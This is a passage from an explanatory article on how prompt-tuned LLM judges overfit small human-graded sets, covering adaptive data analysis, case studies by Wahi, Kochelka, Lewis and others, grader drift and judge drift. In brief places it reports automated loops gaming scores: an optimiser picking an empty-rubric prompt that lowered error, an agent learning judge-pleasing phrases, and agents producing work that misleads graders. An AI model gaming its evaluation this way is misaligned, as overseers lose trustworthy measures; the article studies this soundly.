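| 20 | 63% | 33% | 13% |

Even closely related versions more than double the chance of a false pass.

Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer is partly sensible. How much of its lead is real depends on how much the versions truly differ compared with the noise in their scores. If true agreement varies between versions with variance τ², and chance adds variance σ² to each score, then the expected real lead over the average version is

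observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With 50 conversations, σ is about 5.7 percentage points. If the versions' true agreement has a standard deviation of 3 points, a version that scores 10 points above the average is truly about 2 points above it. With 500 conversations, it would be about 7 points above. Correlated scores help too, because luck that all the versions share doesn't affect the comparison.

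### Rules written from the mismatches

Most teams read the mismatches between the judge's grades and the human grades, then edit the prompt to remove them, so agreement on the graded conversations can rise much faster than it would with blind rewrites.

The new line about refunds raised the support company's judge from 41 matches to 45, and that line will also apply to next month's refund disputes. Four narrow rules, each describing one conversation closely enough to reverse its verdict, would have raised the score just as much but would never apply again. In the extreme case, a prompt that listed all 50 conversations with their grades would reach 100% agreement on them, but the judge would do no better than before on new conversations.

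Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, distinguishes useful rules from memorised ones by whether they would remain correct if every case in the test set were replaced. A useful rule would, because it is based on something true of the domain, such as a published standard, while a memorised rule is based on the cases themselves. A contract-term limit taken from a professional standard can be worded identically to one guessed from three failing cases, so a reviewer has to know where a rule came from.

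Putting graded examples in the judge's prompt is a more direct form of memorisation, because the prompt then contains the human grades for those examples. If ten of the 50 graded conversations serve as examples and the team still counts them when it measures agreement, a judge that matches all ten and 80% of the other 40 will score 84%.

### What happens when each test depends on the last

Statisticians have studied a general form of this problem, called adaptive data analysis. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) consider an analyst who uses n random samples to estimate the population averages of various functions. Each function ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible sample. For a judge, let ψ(x) be 1 if one version of the judge matches the human grade on conversation x, and 0 otherwise. The average of ψ over the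 graded conversations is the measured agreement, and its average over all conversations is the true agreement.

The analyst asks m such questions and wants every answer to lie within some tolerance τ of the truth. If the analyst fixes all the questions before seeing any answers, the number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of m:

n = O( log m / τ² )

Testing many fixed versions therefore widens the margin of error only modestly. With 50 conversations, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees with 95% confidence that one version's measured agreement is within about 19 percentage points of its true agreement. For 20 versions written in advance, all 20 scores are within about 26 points at the same confidence.

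The guarantee changes when the analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, as a team does when it revises a prompt after seeing its score. If the analyst still answers each question with the plain average on the same data, the number of samples required can grow in proportion to m instead of log m. For a fixed set of graded conversations, the worst-case error grows roughly with √(m/n) instead of √(log m / n). Dwork and colleagues note that a single round of adaptation is enough to cause this.

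A rubric with many criteria, each kept because it raised agreement a little, can overfit by combining many small chance matches with the human grades. Suppose the support lead has passed half of the 50 conversations, and take 101 useless grading rules, each of which passes or fails a conversation by tossing a coin. The best rule will match her on about 68% of the conversations by luck. If the team reverses the rules that match her less than half the time and takes a majority vote of all 101, the vote matches her on about 87% of the graded conversations but only 50% of new ones. The rules now match her grades slightly more than half the time by chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 graded conversations, the same vote would match her on only about 60% of them.

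Dwork and colleagues also point to Kaggle, a company that hosts data-analysis competitions. Entrants submit a model, receive its score on a hidden test set, and submit again. At the end, Kaggle scores the best entries on data it has not used before. These final scores often reveal significant overfitting to the hidden test set. Entrants never see the items in that set, but the scores they receive give them enough information to overfit to it. Likewise, a team that runs its judge on a held-out set, dislikes the result and revises the prompt has begun to tune on that set.

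These are worst-case results. A person who makes six edits asks few questions and uses the answers loosely, so they will usually overfit much less than the coin-tossing vote. An automatic search such as GEPA comes closer to the worst case, since it scores many prompts and uses those scores to choose which ones to develop. Dwork and colleagues also designed ways to answer adaptive questions with much smaller errors, and some of the safeguards discussed later start from these. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved their bounds and cites earlier proofs of inherent statistical and computational barriers to preventing false discoveries in adaptive analysis.

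### Six rounds of tuning a code-quality judge

Wahi's field report is the most detailed account of a team tuning a judge in practice. It covers several months of running automatic prompt-improvement loops, mostly on legal and commercial documents. Wahi describes eleven ways the scores went wrong, including human labels that a data pipeline had inverted and an agent that learned to use phrases the judge scored highly. The evidence on tuning the judge itself comes from a different task, grading software quality.

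The test set had 54 code directories, which Wahi also calls repositories, with reference scores on a five-point scale. In each round the judge scored the directories, and the team calculated how often its scores equalled the reference scores and how far apart they were on average. The team then studied the mismatches and changed the judge's prompt. The counts in this table follow from Wahi's percentages:

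| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches (of 54) | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
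| 6 | Rationale written before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric eventually stopped helping and that only changing the output order made a difference. Wahi's explanation is that a model can fail to follow the rubric's wording, but it cannot give its score first if the format requires the reasoning first.

The table shows a clear plateau, and the apparent decline in the early rounds is not meaningful. The first five results differ by at most two directories, and Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by up to one case. The rise in round 6 is less certain than it looks. Wahi reports a rise of 9.3 points, but that is measured from round 5, which had the lowest score. Measured from the starting rubric, the rise is 5.6 points, or three directories. Even if exactly five directories changed between rounds 5 and 6, all for the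 better, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, and any changes for the worse would weaken the result. The fall in mean absolute error supports Wahi's conclusion, but every figure comes from a single run with one family of models.

The score caps in rounds 3 and 5 seem to have been written in response to striking mismatches between the judge's grades and a human expert's. Wahi describes a backend service that never released its memory, which the judge gave 4 for robustness and the expert gave 1. An interface component that never closed its subscriptions got 4 overall from the judge and 2 from the expert. The two caps address exactly these defects. They may have corrected the grades in these cases, but neither brought agreement across the 54 directories above its starting level.

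### The 80% that became 51.9%

In the same paper, the team tuned the judge on 15 of the 54 directories, where its scores exactly matched the human scores 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the match rate across all 54 was 51.9%. Wahi presents the gap as overfitting to the subset.

The true gap is wider than the difference between these two figures, because the 54 directories include the 15 used for tuning. The judge matched the human grades on 12 of those 15 (80%) and, in the full run, on 28 of the 54 (51.9%). If the subset result still held in the full run, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%. A difference this large in this direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

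Besides overfitting and chance, a change in the source of the labels could explain the result. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the directories. The other 39 were labelled by a strong model that the team had tuned on the engineers' scores until it came within 0.3 points of them on average. Wahi counts this among the study's limitations. When the test moved beyond the human-scored directories, the standard the judge was compared with also changed, from people's scores to another model's.

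By a rough calculation, the change of labels could account for about half of the fall from 80% to 41%. If the scores are whole numbers, an average error of 0.3 means that the labelling model was wrong on at most 30% of the directories. Suppose it was wrong on exactly 30%, and its mistakes were independent of the judge's. A judge that matched people on 80% of directories would then match the model's labels on 56% to 62%. The rest of the fall would come from overfitting or some other difference between the two groups.

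Even that split is uncertain, because the 0.3 comes from tuning a model on 15 directories until it passed a threshold, and the labels on the other 39 may be considerably worse. If they are, bad labels could explain the whole gap. But if the judge and the labelling model tend to make the same mistakes, those mistakes would raise their agreement and hide some of the overfitting. Only human scores for the 39 directories could settle the question. Wahi also gives the size of the tuning subset as 15 in one place and 10 in another. With a subset of 10, the judge would have matched 20 of the other 44 directories, or 45%, so the result would not change much.

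### A broken prompt that won

A tuning loop can also exploit a fault in how it calculates agreement. In an early prototype of Wahi's loop, the model that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge returned unstructured prose without the expected scores. The program that read this output then entered a 3 for every aspect of quality, without reporting an error.

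The original working judge tended to give 4s and 5s, while the human scores were lower, so those constant 3s cut the mean absolute error from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore selected the empty prompt as the best version, and Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it.

A judge that gives all code the same score on a five-point scale is like a pass/fail judge that passes everything. Its scores don't show which code is better, but they can still lower the mean absolute error. This failure didn't require tuning on the content of the human grades. The loop only had to try enough versions for a useless judge to improve the error.

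### A comparison with human grades on both sides

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test than Wahi's, because people graded both the tuning set and the held-out set. They studied whether language models distort facts that the models find implausible. Nine models turned short database entries, some true and some deliberately false, into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. A judge then scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text reproduced its entry.

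The researchers graded 540 texts for tuning and another 108 as a held-out set, using the same sampling design for both. They revised the judge's prompt on the 540 texts with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. They then ran the finished prompt on both sets with DeepSeek and with three other models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Weighted kappa in this table is a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

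| Judge | Weighted kappa, tuning set | Weighted kappa, held-out set | Exact agreement, tuning set | Exact agreement, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview (used for tuning) | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |

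DeepSeek was the only model used to tune the prompt, and the only one whose agreement with the human grades fell sharply on held-out texts. If those texts had been harder to grade, the other judges' agreement should have fallen too, but measured by exact matches it rose. Kochelka and colleagues take DeepSeek's fall as a sign of overfitting and poor generalisation.

The other judges used the same prompt, and their results were stable. If the prompt had contained many rules that only worked for particular tuning texts, their scores should have been inflated on the tuning set too. More likely, the revisions suited the way DeepSeek in particular graded those 540 texts.

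The evidence comes from one tuned judge and one held-out set of 108 texts. DeepSeek's 6.7-point fall in exact agreement is within sampling error, though its fall in kappa is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek may also have been a less consistent judge to begin with. But the result shows that several hundred graded items don't always prevent a judge from losing agreement on new ones.

The study's result also depended on the choice of judge. DeepSeek scored texts based on false entries 0.177 points lower for faithfulness than texts based on true ones. With Kimi, the researchers' main judge, the difference was only 0.049. Kochelka and colleagues point out that they could not have foreseen this from DeepSeek's results on the tuning set, where 80.9% of its scores were within one point of the human ones.

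### A recalibrated judge that held up

Tuning on very few grades does not always lead to overfitting. In *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (Lewis, 2026), the judge assessed how relevant search results were to a developer's queries about past conversations with a coding agent. Five small language models graded each result from 0 to 3. In 741 cases no grade won a majority, so Lewis added a sixth vote from Claude Opus.

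Before relying on Opus, Lewis compared it with 23 human grades from a pilot. It matched 17 of them, or 74%. The search results were excerpts from longer conversations, and the mismatches arose because Opus marked down excerpts that broke off before the answer. Lewis added an instruction to grade whether the conversation dealt with the topic of the query, not whether the visible excerpt contained the full answer. Opus then matched 22 of the 23 grades, or 95.7%.

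That figure is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from the same 23 grades that prompted the change. But Lewis then compared Opus with 85 further human grades, and it matched 82 of them (96.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 99%). The other three were each off by one grade. These results show no sign of the drop in agreement that overfitting would produce.

The 85 items all came from the 741 cases on which the small models had split. Opus's vote counted in these cases, so it was sensible to check them. But the 85 are not a random sample of all the search results, as Lewis acknowledges, and the paper does not explain how they were picked from the 741. Agreement on cases that divided five small models may differ from agreement on ordinary ones. Lewis also describes Opus as validated on 108 human grades, but 23 of those were used to revise it, so the other 85 are the relevant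 test.

The most plausible reason for the good result is that Lewis made a single correction, which addressed a general misunderstanding of the task and fixed five mismatches at once. It would have been a reasonable instruction to give a human grader who had never seen the 23 items.

### A gain measured on ten questions

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) also reports an improvement on items kept out of the tuning. The judge grades ChatInvent, an agent that AstraZeneca uses for drug discovery. Five experts graded ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance and clarity, and for whether the agent kept to its intended scope. The researchers tuned the judge on 20 of the questions and evaluated it on the other 10.

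An exact match between the judge and the experts' majority vote scored 1, a difference of one step scored 0.5 and a difference of two steps scored 0. Adding expert-graded examples to the judge's prompt raised average agreement from 0.800 to 0.862. The method, LabeledFewShot, does not search through many rewritten prompts, so there was less chance of choosing one that scored well by luck.

But the evaluation had only 40 grades, four for each of ten questions, so the whole gain is 2.5 points out of 40. That could be five grades each moving one step closer to the experts'.

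The ten evaluation questions were not entirely new either. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as their judge by comparing four models on all 30 questions, including those ten. The 30 questions also came from a pool of 100 made up of only 20 basic questions, each phrased five ways. Unless the split kept all the phrasings of a question together, some of the evaluation questions were probably rewordings of tuning questions. An example in the prompt could then have been nearly the same as the item being tested.

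The starting figure of 0.800 is also hard to reconcile with the 16 one-step disagreements between the original judge and the experts that Granqvist and colleagues list elsewhere in the paper. Across all 30 questions, those disagreements give an average of about 0.93 by the same formula. The two figures are compatible only if all 16 disagreements fell within the ten evaluation questions, or if the researchers calculated the figures from different runs or in different ways. The result is consistent with a real improvement but is weak evidence of its size.

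### When overfitting is likely

The risk of overfitting is greatest when a team has few graded items, tries many versions of the judge and only just reaches its threshold. If a judge's true agreement with the human grades is 80%, a score of 45 out of 50 conversations on the twentieth attempt is close to what luck would produce. Luck is a poor explanation for a score of 49 on the first attempt, because the same judge would do that well only about once in 5,000 tries.

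Grading more items makes this kind of luck much less likely. With 200 conversations, the chance that any of 20 independent versions with a true agreement of 80% reaches 90% is about 0.2%. Smaller overstatements are still likely, however. If the true agreement is 87%, the chance that at least one of the 20 versions reaches 90% is over 90%.

The risk of overfitting depends on the kind of revision as well as the number. One instruction that clears up a misunderstanding and fixes several mismatches will probably work on new items, as Lewis's did, but a series of exceptions, each added for a single conversation, probably won't. Automatic search increases the risk because it can try far more versions than a person can and doesn't draw on independent knowledge of which rules make sense in the domain. Even grading new items in every round did not prevent overfitting in some of Zhen and colleagues'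 experiments.

A small number of grades is therefore a warning sign but not proof of overfitting. Lewis's judge still agreed with human grades after tuning on 23 of them, while the DeepSeek judge's agreement fell after tuning on 540. In both cases the score on the tuning items didn't predict the result, and the researchers found out only by grading more items.

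## What if the human grades are inconsistent, wrong or changing?

Grading more items can expose an overfit judge only if the new grades are reliable. Human grades depend on who gives them, when, and under which rubric. Suppose the support company has stopped allowing refunds on opened goods, but the support lead hasn't heard and still passes every conversation in which the agent offers one. A judge that also passes these conversations could match her grades on all 50 graded conversations and on a large held-out set, and still be wrong every time a customer asks about opened goods.

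### Graders who form their criteria by grading

Even a well-informed grader may not begin with a settled standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that turns a developer's grades into automatic checks on a language model's outputs. They built it into ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. It works as follows:

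1. The developer asks GPT-4 to propose criteria based on the prompt under test, writes criteria by hand, or grades at least five outputs first.
2. The developer edits the list and decides, for each criterion, whether Python code or a language model should check it.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks per criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs. While this happens, the developer marks outputs good or bad with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
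4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best fits the grades, and a report card shows how well the final set matches them.

The fit combines two rates. Coverage C is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate F is the share of good outputs that they also fail. The reported scores follow

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

which is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates.

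Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses both criteria and checks without human input on the criteria. One task was to extract details such as symptoms from 84 transcripts of medical calls without revealing personal information. The other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all of these grades, and EvalGen received 16 per task.

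| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen did as well or better with fewer checks and far fewer grades. But the researchers chose its criteria themselves, and two of them supplied the reference grades, which probably helped it. The checks still missed two-thirds of the bad medical outputs and rejected 39% of the good product descriptions.

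The more influential result came from a study of nine practitioners who had built products on language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They were given a prompt that asked a model to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, along with the model's outputs for 100 tweets. Seven began with criteria and two with grading. Most liked EvalGen as a starting point, but the participants disagreed about whether its checks matched their grades, with answers ranging from 1 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a median of 4.

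Shankar and colleagues trace the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria, which they needed for grading but worked out only as they graded. The researchers call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

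Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A grader who does this will look very reliable, but their grades no longer record what they think.

We don't know how long criteria drift lasts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs keep coming. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common mistakes. But their nine participants worked for under an hour on a task that was mostly not their own, so we can't tell from the study how a support lead with years of experience and a written policy would behave. Her criteria would probably drift less, though refund disputes unlike any she has seen could still change them.

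### Two standards in one tuning set

If a grader's criteria change partway through a tuning set, the early and late grades follow different standards. Suppose that in 12 of the support lead's 50 conversations, the agent solves the problem but asks for the order number twice. She fails the six in the first half of the set. By the second half she has decided that this is a minor fault, so she passes the other six.

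A judge that treats all 12 alike will disagree with her on six, whichever standard it applies, so it can match at most 44 of the 50 grades, or 88%. To reach the 90% threshold, the judge would have to rely on some accidental difference between the early and late conversations, such as the product involved. A judge that applied her current standard perfectly would therefore fail, while an overfitted one could pass.

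A held-out set wouldn't reveal that mixed grading standards are causing the judge's low agreement with the human grades. If the team splits the grades at random, both parts contain the same mixture, so agreement is low on both. The team might easily conclude that the judge needs a better model or a longer rubric.

Methods for tuning judges usually treat the human grades as fixed. Shankar and colleagues point out that AutoCalibrate, the prompt-search system from Liu and colleagues, needs expert scores based on settled criteria. They also warn that any change to the system under test can shift the criteria again. In the support company's loop, each revision of the agent could produce conversations that make the lead reconsider what counts as a pass.

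### When more than one verdict is defensible

Even a single grader with a stable standard may consider more than one grade reasonable for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or when the rubric leaves a term such as "toxic" partly undefined.

Most grading forms allow only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice and contrast it with a response set, in which the grader marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Forced choice loses information. If half the graders pass a conversation and half fail it, each grader may be sure of their answer, or all of them may think either grade is fine and pick one arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced grades alone can't recover the response sets unless graders have instructions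 for cases where several answers fit, such as a "maybe" option reserved for those cases.

Unreliable human grades can change which judge looks best. Suppose 80 of 100 support conversations have a clear verdict and the other 20 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, the support lead gives the agent the benefit of the doubt and passes all 20. Judge A also passes them all and judge B fails them all, so judge A looks better on these 20 even though either verdict is reasonable.

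| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear conversations graded correctly (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Borderline conversations passed (of 20) | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement with the lead's forced grades | 92% | 78% |
| Verdicts the lead would accept as reasonable | 92% | 98% |

Judge A clears a 90% threshold and judge B falls well short, although A gives eight indefensible verdicts and B only two. The company might also have a preference about how to count doubtful conversations. If it wants them all to fail, B matches that policy on 98 conversations and A on 72. If it wants them to pass, A is the better choice. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever will use the judge's verdicts should make this decision, whereas forced choice leaves it to the habits of the graders and the model.

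The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factuality and toxicity, with nine commercial language models as judges. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice grades performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In a toxicity example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second from last, although Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets.

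The toxicity reversal depends on an assumption. The comments came from Civil Comments, a public dataset whose graders had each given a single answer, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" merged into one category. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume a probability β that a grader in this category would also have accepted "toxic". In a case study with five judges, they varied β and measured how often a judge's ratings led to the same decision to filter a comment as the human ratings did:

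| Assumed β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Sonnet was the better judge if β was 0.2 or less, and Mistral Small was better if β was 0.3 or more. We can't tell from the single-answer grades which value is right. This strongly supports the warning about forced choice, but gives weaker support to the claim that Mistral Small was truly the best judge of toxicity.

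### How many people should grade each item?

One person's grade can't show how contested an item is, so many research teams collect three to five grades and take the majority. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes how researchers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested whether this is enough. They built a simulator of human grading and calibrated it on five real datasets covering toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. The simulator generated grades for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount. The researchers then tried thousands of ways to split a grading budget between more items and more graders per item, to see which reliably detected the difference.

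One to five graders per item were often too few to make the comparison reproducible, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 grades in total could be enough if the researchers divided them well between items and graders, but more grades divided badly could still give misleading results.

Simple probability helps to explain why so few graders fall short. The table gives the chance that a majority vote matches the view of most people, if the graders are a random sample of them:

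| Graders per item | 60% of people would pass the item | 80% of people would pass the item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% |
| 11 | 75% | 99% |

If people split 60 to 40 on an item, a majority vote of five graders will favor the minority view about a third of the time. Five graders are also too few to measure the split, because the standard error of the observed share is 22 percentage points.

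The best way to divide grades between items and graders depends on what the team measures. According to The Decoder, comparing a model with the majority verdict works best with many items and few graders on each, whereas measuring the spread of opinion needs fewer items and many more graders. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also used simulation to compare pairs of models on seven datasets, and found that, with the total number of grades fixed, as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than fewer.

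*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) instead found that, with a fixed budget, grading each document once gave consistently more stable results than grading half as many documents twice. The study had only three grades per item, so it couldn't test ten or more. But its finding fits the general pattern that extra items matter more when the team wants a single overall comparison.

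Guerdan and colleagues come closest to studying how to choose a judge. In their simulations, moving from one grade per item to three improved the choice more than any other change they tested. This tripled the total number of grades, so it doesn't contradict the case for grading more items on a fixed budget. With clear instructions for borderline items, one grade per item led to judges as good as those chosen with three grades per item under unclear instructions.

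For a small team that only wants to know whether the judge matches a pass/fail standard, these results favour grading more conversations before adding graders to each. The team still needs several people to grade some of the same conversations to find out how much they agree on the standard. The simulations don't give an exact number for this, because most of them compared models on subjects such as toxicity, where people probably disagree more than they would about a refund policy.

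### Fitting one person or one group

Relying on one principal expert, as Husain advises, avoids much of this disagreement, but the judge may then overfit by learning the expert's personal habits along with the company's standard. A held-out set graded by the same expert can't reveal this, because the same habits affect those grades too.

Two EvalGen participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output but meant different things by it. One didn't want the model to extract anything that appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag, so a tweet with #Nike shouldn't produce an entry for Nike. The other wanted the entry for Nike, but without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the hashtag symbol. It matched the second participant's grades and conflicted with the first's. The first participant had been unsure about the criterion and could refine it only after grading several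 outputs. A judge tuned to either participant's grades would have conflicted with the other's.

With pass/fail grades, you can bound how often a judge tuned to one person's grades will match another's. Suppose a judge matches the support lead on 95% of conversations, and the lead matches a colleague on 80% of them. The judge then matches the colleague on between 75% and 85%. The 95% measures agreement with only the lead, and further tuning on her grades can't raise the judge's agreement with the colleague much above 80%, because she and the colleague agree only that often.

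Adding graders helps less than it seems to if each grader has stable habits. A harsh grader is harsh on every item, so those errors don't cancel out over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated this by tracking individual graders across items. For one error measure, the best number of grades per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations graded for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Giving separate batches of items to separate groups of graders also increased the variation, because each batch's grades reflected the habits of its group.

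A team can make the same mistake with a whole group. If all the graders work in the support department, the judge may learn what support staff consider a good answer, and customers or the legal department might disagree. The EvalGen case shows that individuals can differ in this way, but it involves only two people and one criterion, so we can't use it to estimate how much less a judge would typically agree with another group.

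### An import error that removed correct rules

Sometimes people grade correctly but the recorded grade is wrong. Wahi describes such a case from the contract-review work behind the tuning experiments discussed earlier. Human reviewers had decided whether each contract clause broke the rules, marked the relevant text and written a reason. A program then converted their feedback into reference labels. If a particular piece of text was missing from a record's metadata, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment explicitly described a violation.

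One affected agreement lacked tax clauses required in its jurisdiction. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the reference label was "compliant", so the judge counted the report as a false alarm. The automatic optimiser, which rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its score, responded by deleting the rules on tax compliance. The agent's score went up, but it became worse at reviewing contracts.

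A judge tuned on these labels would have learned the same mistake. Measuring agreement more carefully wouldn't have helped, because held-out labels from the same import program would have contained the same error. Anyone who read the reviewers' written reasons beside the labels could have seen that they conflicted. Outsiders can't inspect these internal systems, so the case shows how such a failure happens but not how common it is.

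### What regrading can reveal

A support lead can learn a lot about why her grades and the judge's disagree by grading the same conversations again without seeing either set of grades. Random slips, a shared bias and a real change of standard each produce different results.

**Random slips** come from tiredness, haste or a misread message. If she gives the wrong grade with probability e on every conversation, independently each time, her two sets of grades will differ on a share 2e(1 − e) of them. An error rate of 10% would change about nine grades in 50. Slips also lower the score of a good judge. If the judge gives the right verdict on a share a of conversations, and its errors are unrelated to hers, then

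measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If e is 10%, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores only 86%, and a perfect one scores 90%. Tuning the judge past 90% can only teach it to reproduce her slips. Her slips affect a comparison between two judges less, because they lower both scores. Guerdan and colleagues found in their simulations that random grader error often had only a modest effect on which judge ranked first.

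Regrading by the same person, or by people who share her bias, won't reveal that bias. If the support lead doesn't know the rule about opened goods, she will pass conversations that break it both times. Colleagues with the same training will pass them too, and adding more of these graders will make the wrong grade look better supported. To find the error, the company needs someone with different knowledge, or evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as the written policy or the record of refunds it later had to reverse. Agents can also produce work that misleads most graders in the same direction, and regrading by similar people would miss that too.

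**A change of standard** is legitimate when the grader has learned something or the company has changed its policy. The grades then tend to change in one direction and for one kind of conversation, and she can explain why. Random slips should turn passes into fails about as often as fails into passes, even when most conversations are passes. If eight grades change, slips would move all eight in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The old grades were reasonable when she gave them, but they no longer describe what the company wants, so the team has to regrade every conversation of that kind before it measures the judge again.

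Borderline conversations can look like slips, because the grader may change her grades on them in either direction. Asking her which grades she would accept distinguishes the two, because she will recognise a slip as a mistake but defend both grades on a borderline conversation.

Many teams regrade only the conversations on which the judge and the human disagree, which distorts the result. The support company's first judge matched 41 of 50 grades. If the lead reviews the nine mismatches and changes four of her grades to agree with the judge, agreement rises to 45 and the judge passes the threshold without any change to its prompt. Some of those corrections may be right, but she has had no chance to find the conversations that she and the judge both got wrong, which are all among the 41 matches. A fair check also includes a random sample of the matches, mixed in so that she can't tell them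 from the mismatches.

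## Why does a judge that once agreed with people stop agreeing?

A judge can do well on a fair test against reliable grades and still agree less with people a few months later. The usual name for this is judge drift. At the support company, it could have any of four causes:

- Customers start asking about things that were rare or absent in the 50 graded conversations.
- The company changes its policy, and with it the right grade for some conversations.
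- The provider changes the model behind the name that the team uses for its judge.
- The team revises the agent, whose conversations no longer resemble those the support lead graded.

Only a change of model alters the judge itself. In the other three cases, the judge would still grade the original 50 conversations as before, apart from random variation between runs.

### How an unchanged judge loses agreement

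Overall agreement depends on how common each kind of conversation is, as well as on the share of bad outputs. Suppose the judge matches the support lead on 95% of ordinary conversations but only 60% of refund disputes. If disputes make up 10% of conversations, overall agreement is 91.5%. If a faulty product raises their share to 40%, agreement falls to 81%, even though the judge grades each kind as well as before.

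A policy change can lower agreement sharply because every earlier match becomes a mismatch wherever the new rule reverses the correct pass/fail grade. Suppose the judge matched 95% of human grades on every kind of conversation, and a ban on refunds for opened goods reverses the correct grade for 10% of conversations. The judge now matches only 5% of the grades in that group, and overall agreement drops to 86%. Criteria drift has a similar effect, but it happens gradually as people grade, while a rule change has a known date.

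Revising the agent can make the judge less useful without lowering agreement. The support company's judge caught six of the ten bad conversations and wrongly failed one good one, so it matched 45 of the 50 grades. Suppose the team fixes the six faults it caught, and the judge passes the corrected conversations. The judge still matches 45 of the 50 grades, but it catches none of the four remaining bad conversations. Optimising the agent against the judge strengthens this effect.

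### A sudden shift in a stream of 500 turns

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested whether repeated recalibration can keep up when the cases change. They used 600 German and English e-commerce conversations that people had annotated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In each run, a judge scored a stream of 500 conversation turns on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the judge's mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its score and the mean of three human scores.

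The judge was either GPT-5.4-nano or a compressed version of the open-weight model Gemma 4. The researchers tried five ways of revising its prompt, alone and in sequence:

- GEPA, the prompt search used in several earlier studies.
- SIMBA, which studies the judge's past attempts and adds either a rule or worked examples at each step.
- Rubric Synthesis, in which the larger GPT-5.4 writes six rubrics from scratch and six revisions of the current one. The program keeps the best scorer of these twelve and the current rubric.
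- Simulated annealing, which picks graded examples for the prompt by changing one at a time. It sometimes accepts a worse set so that the search doesn't get stuck.
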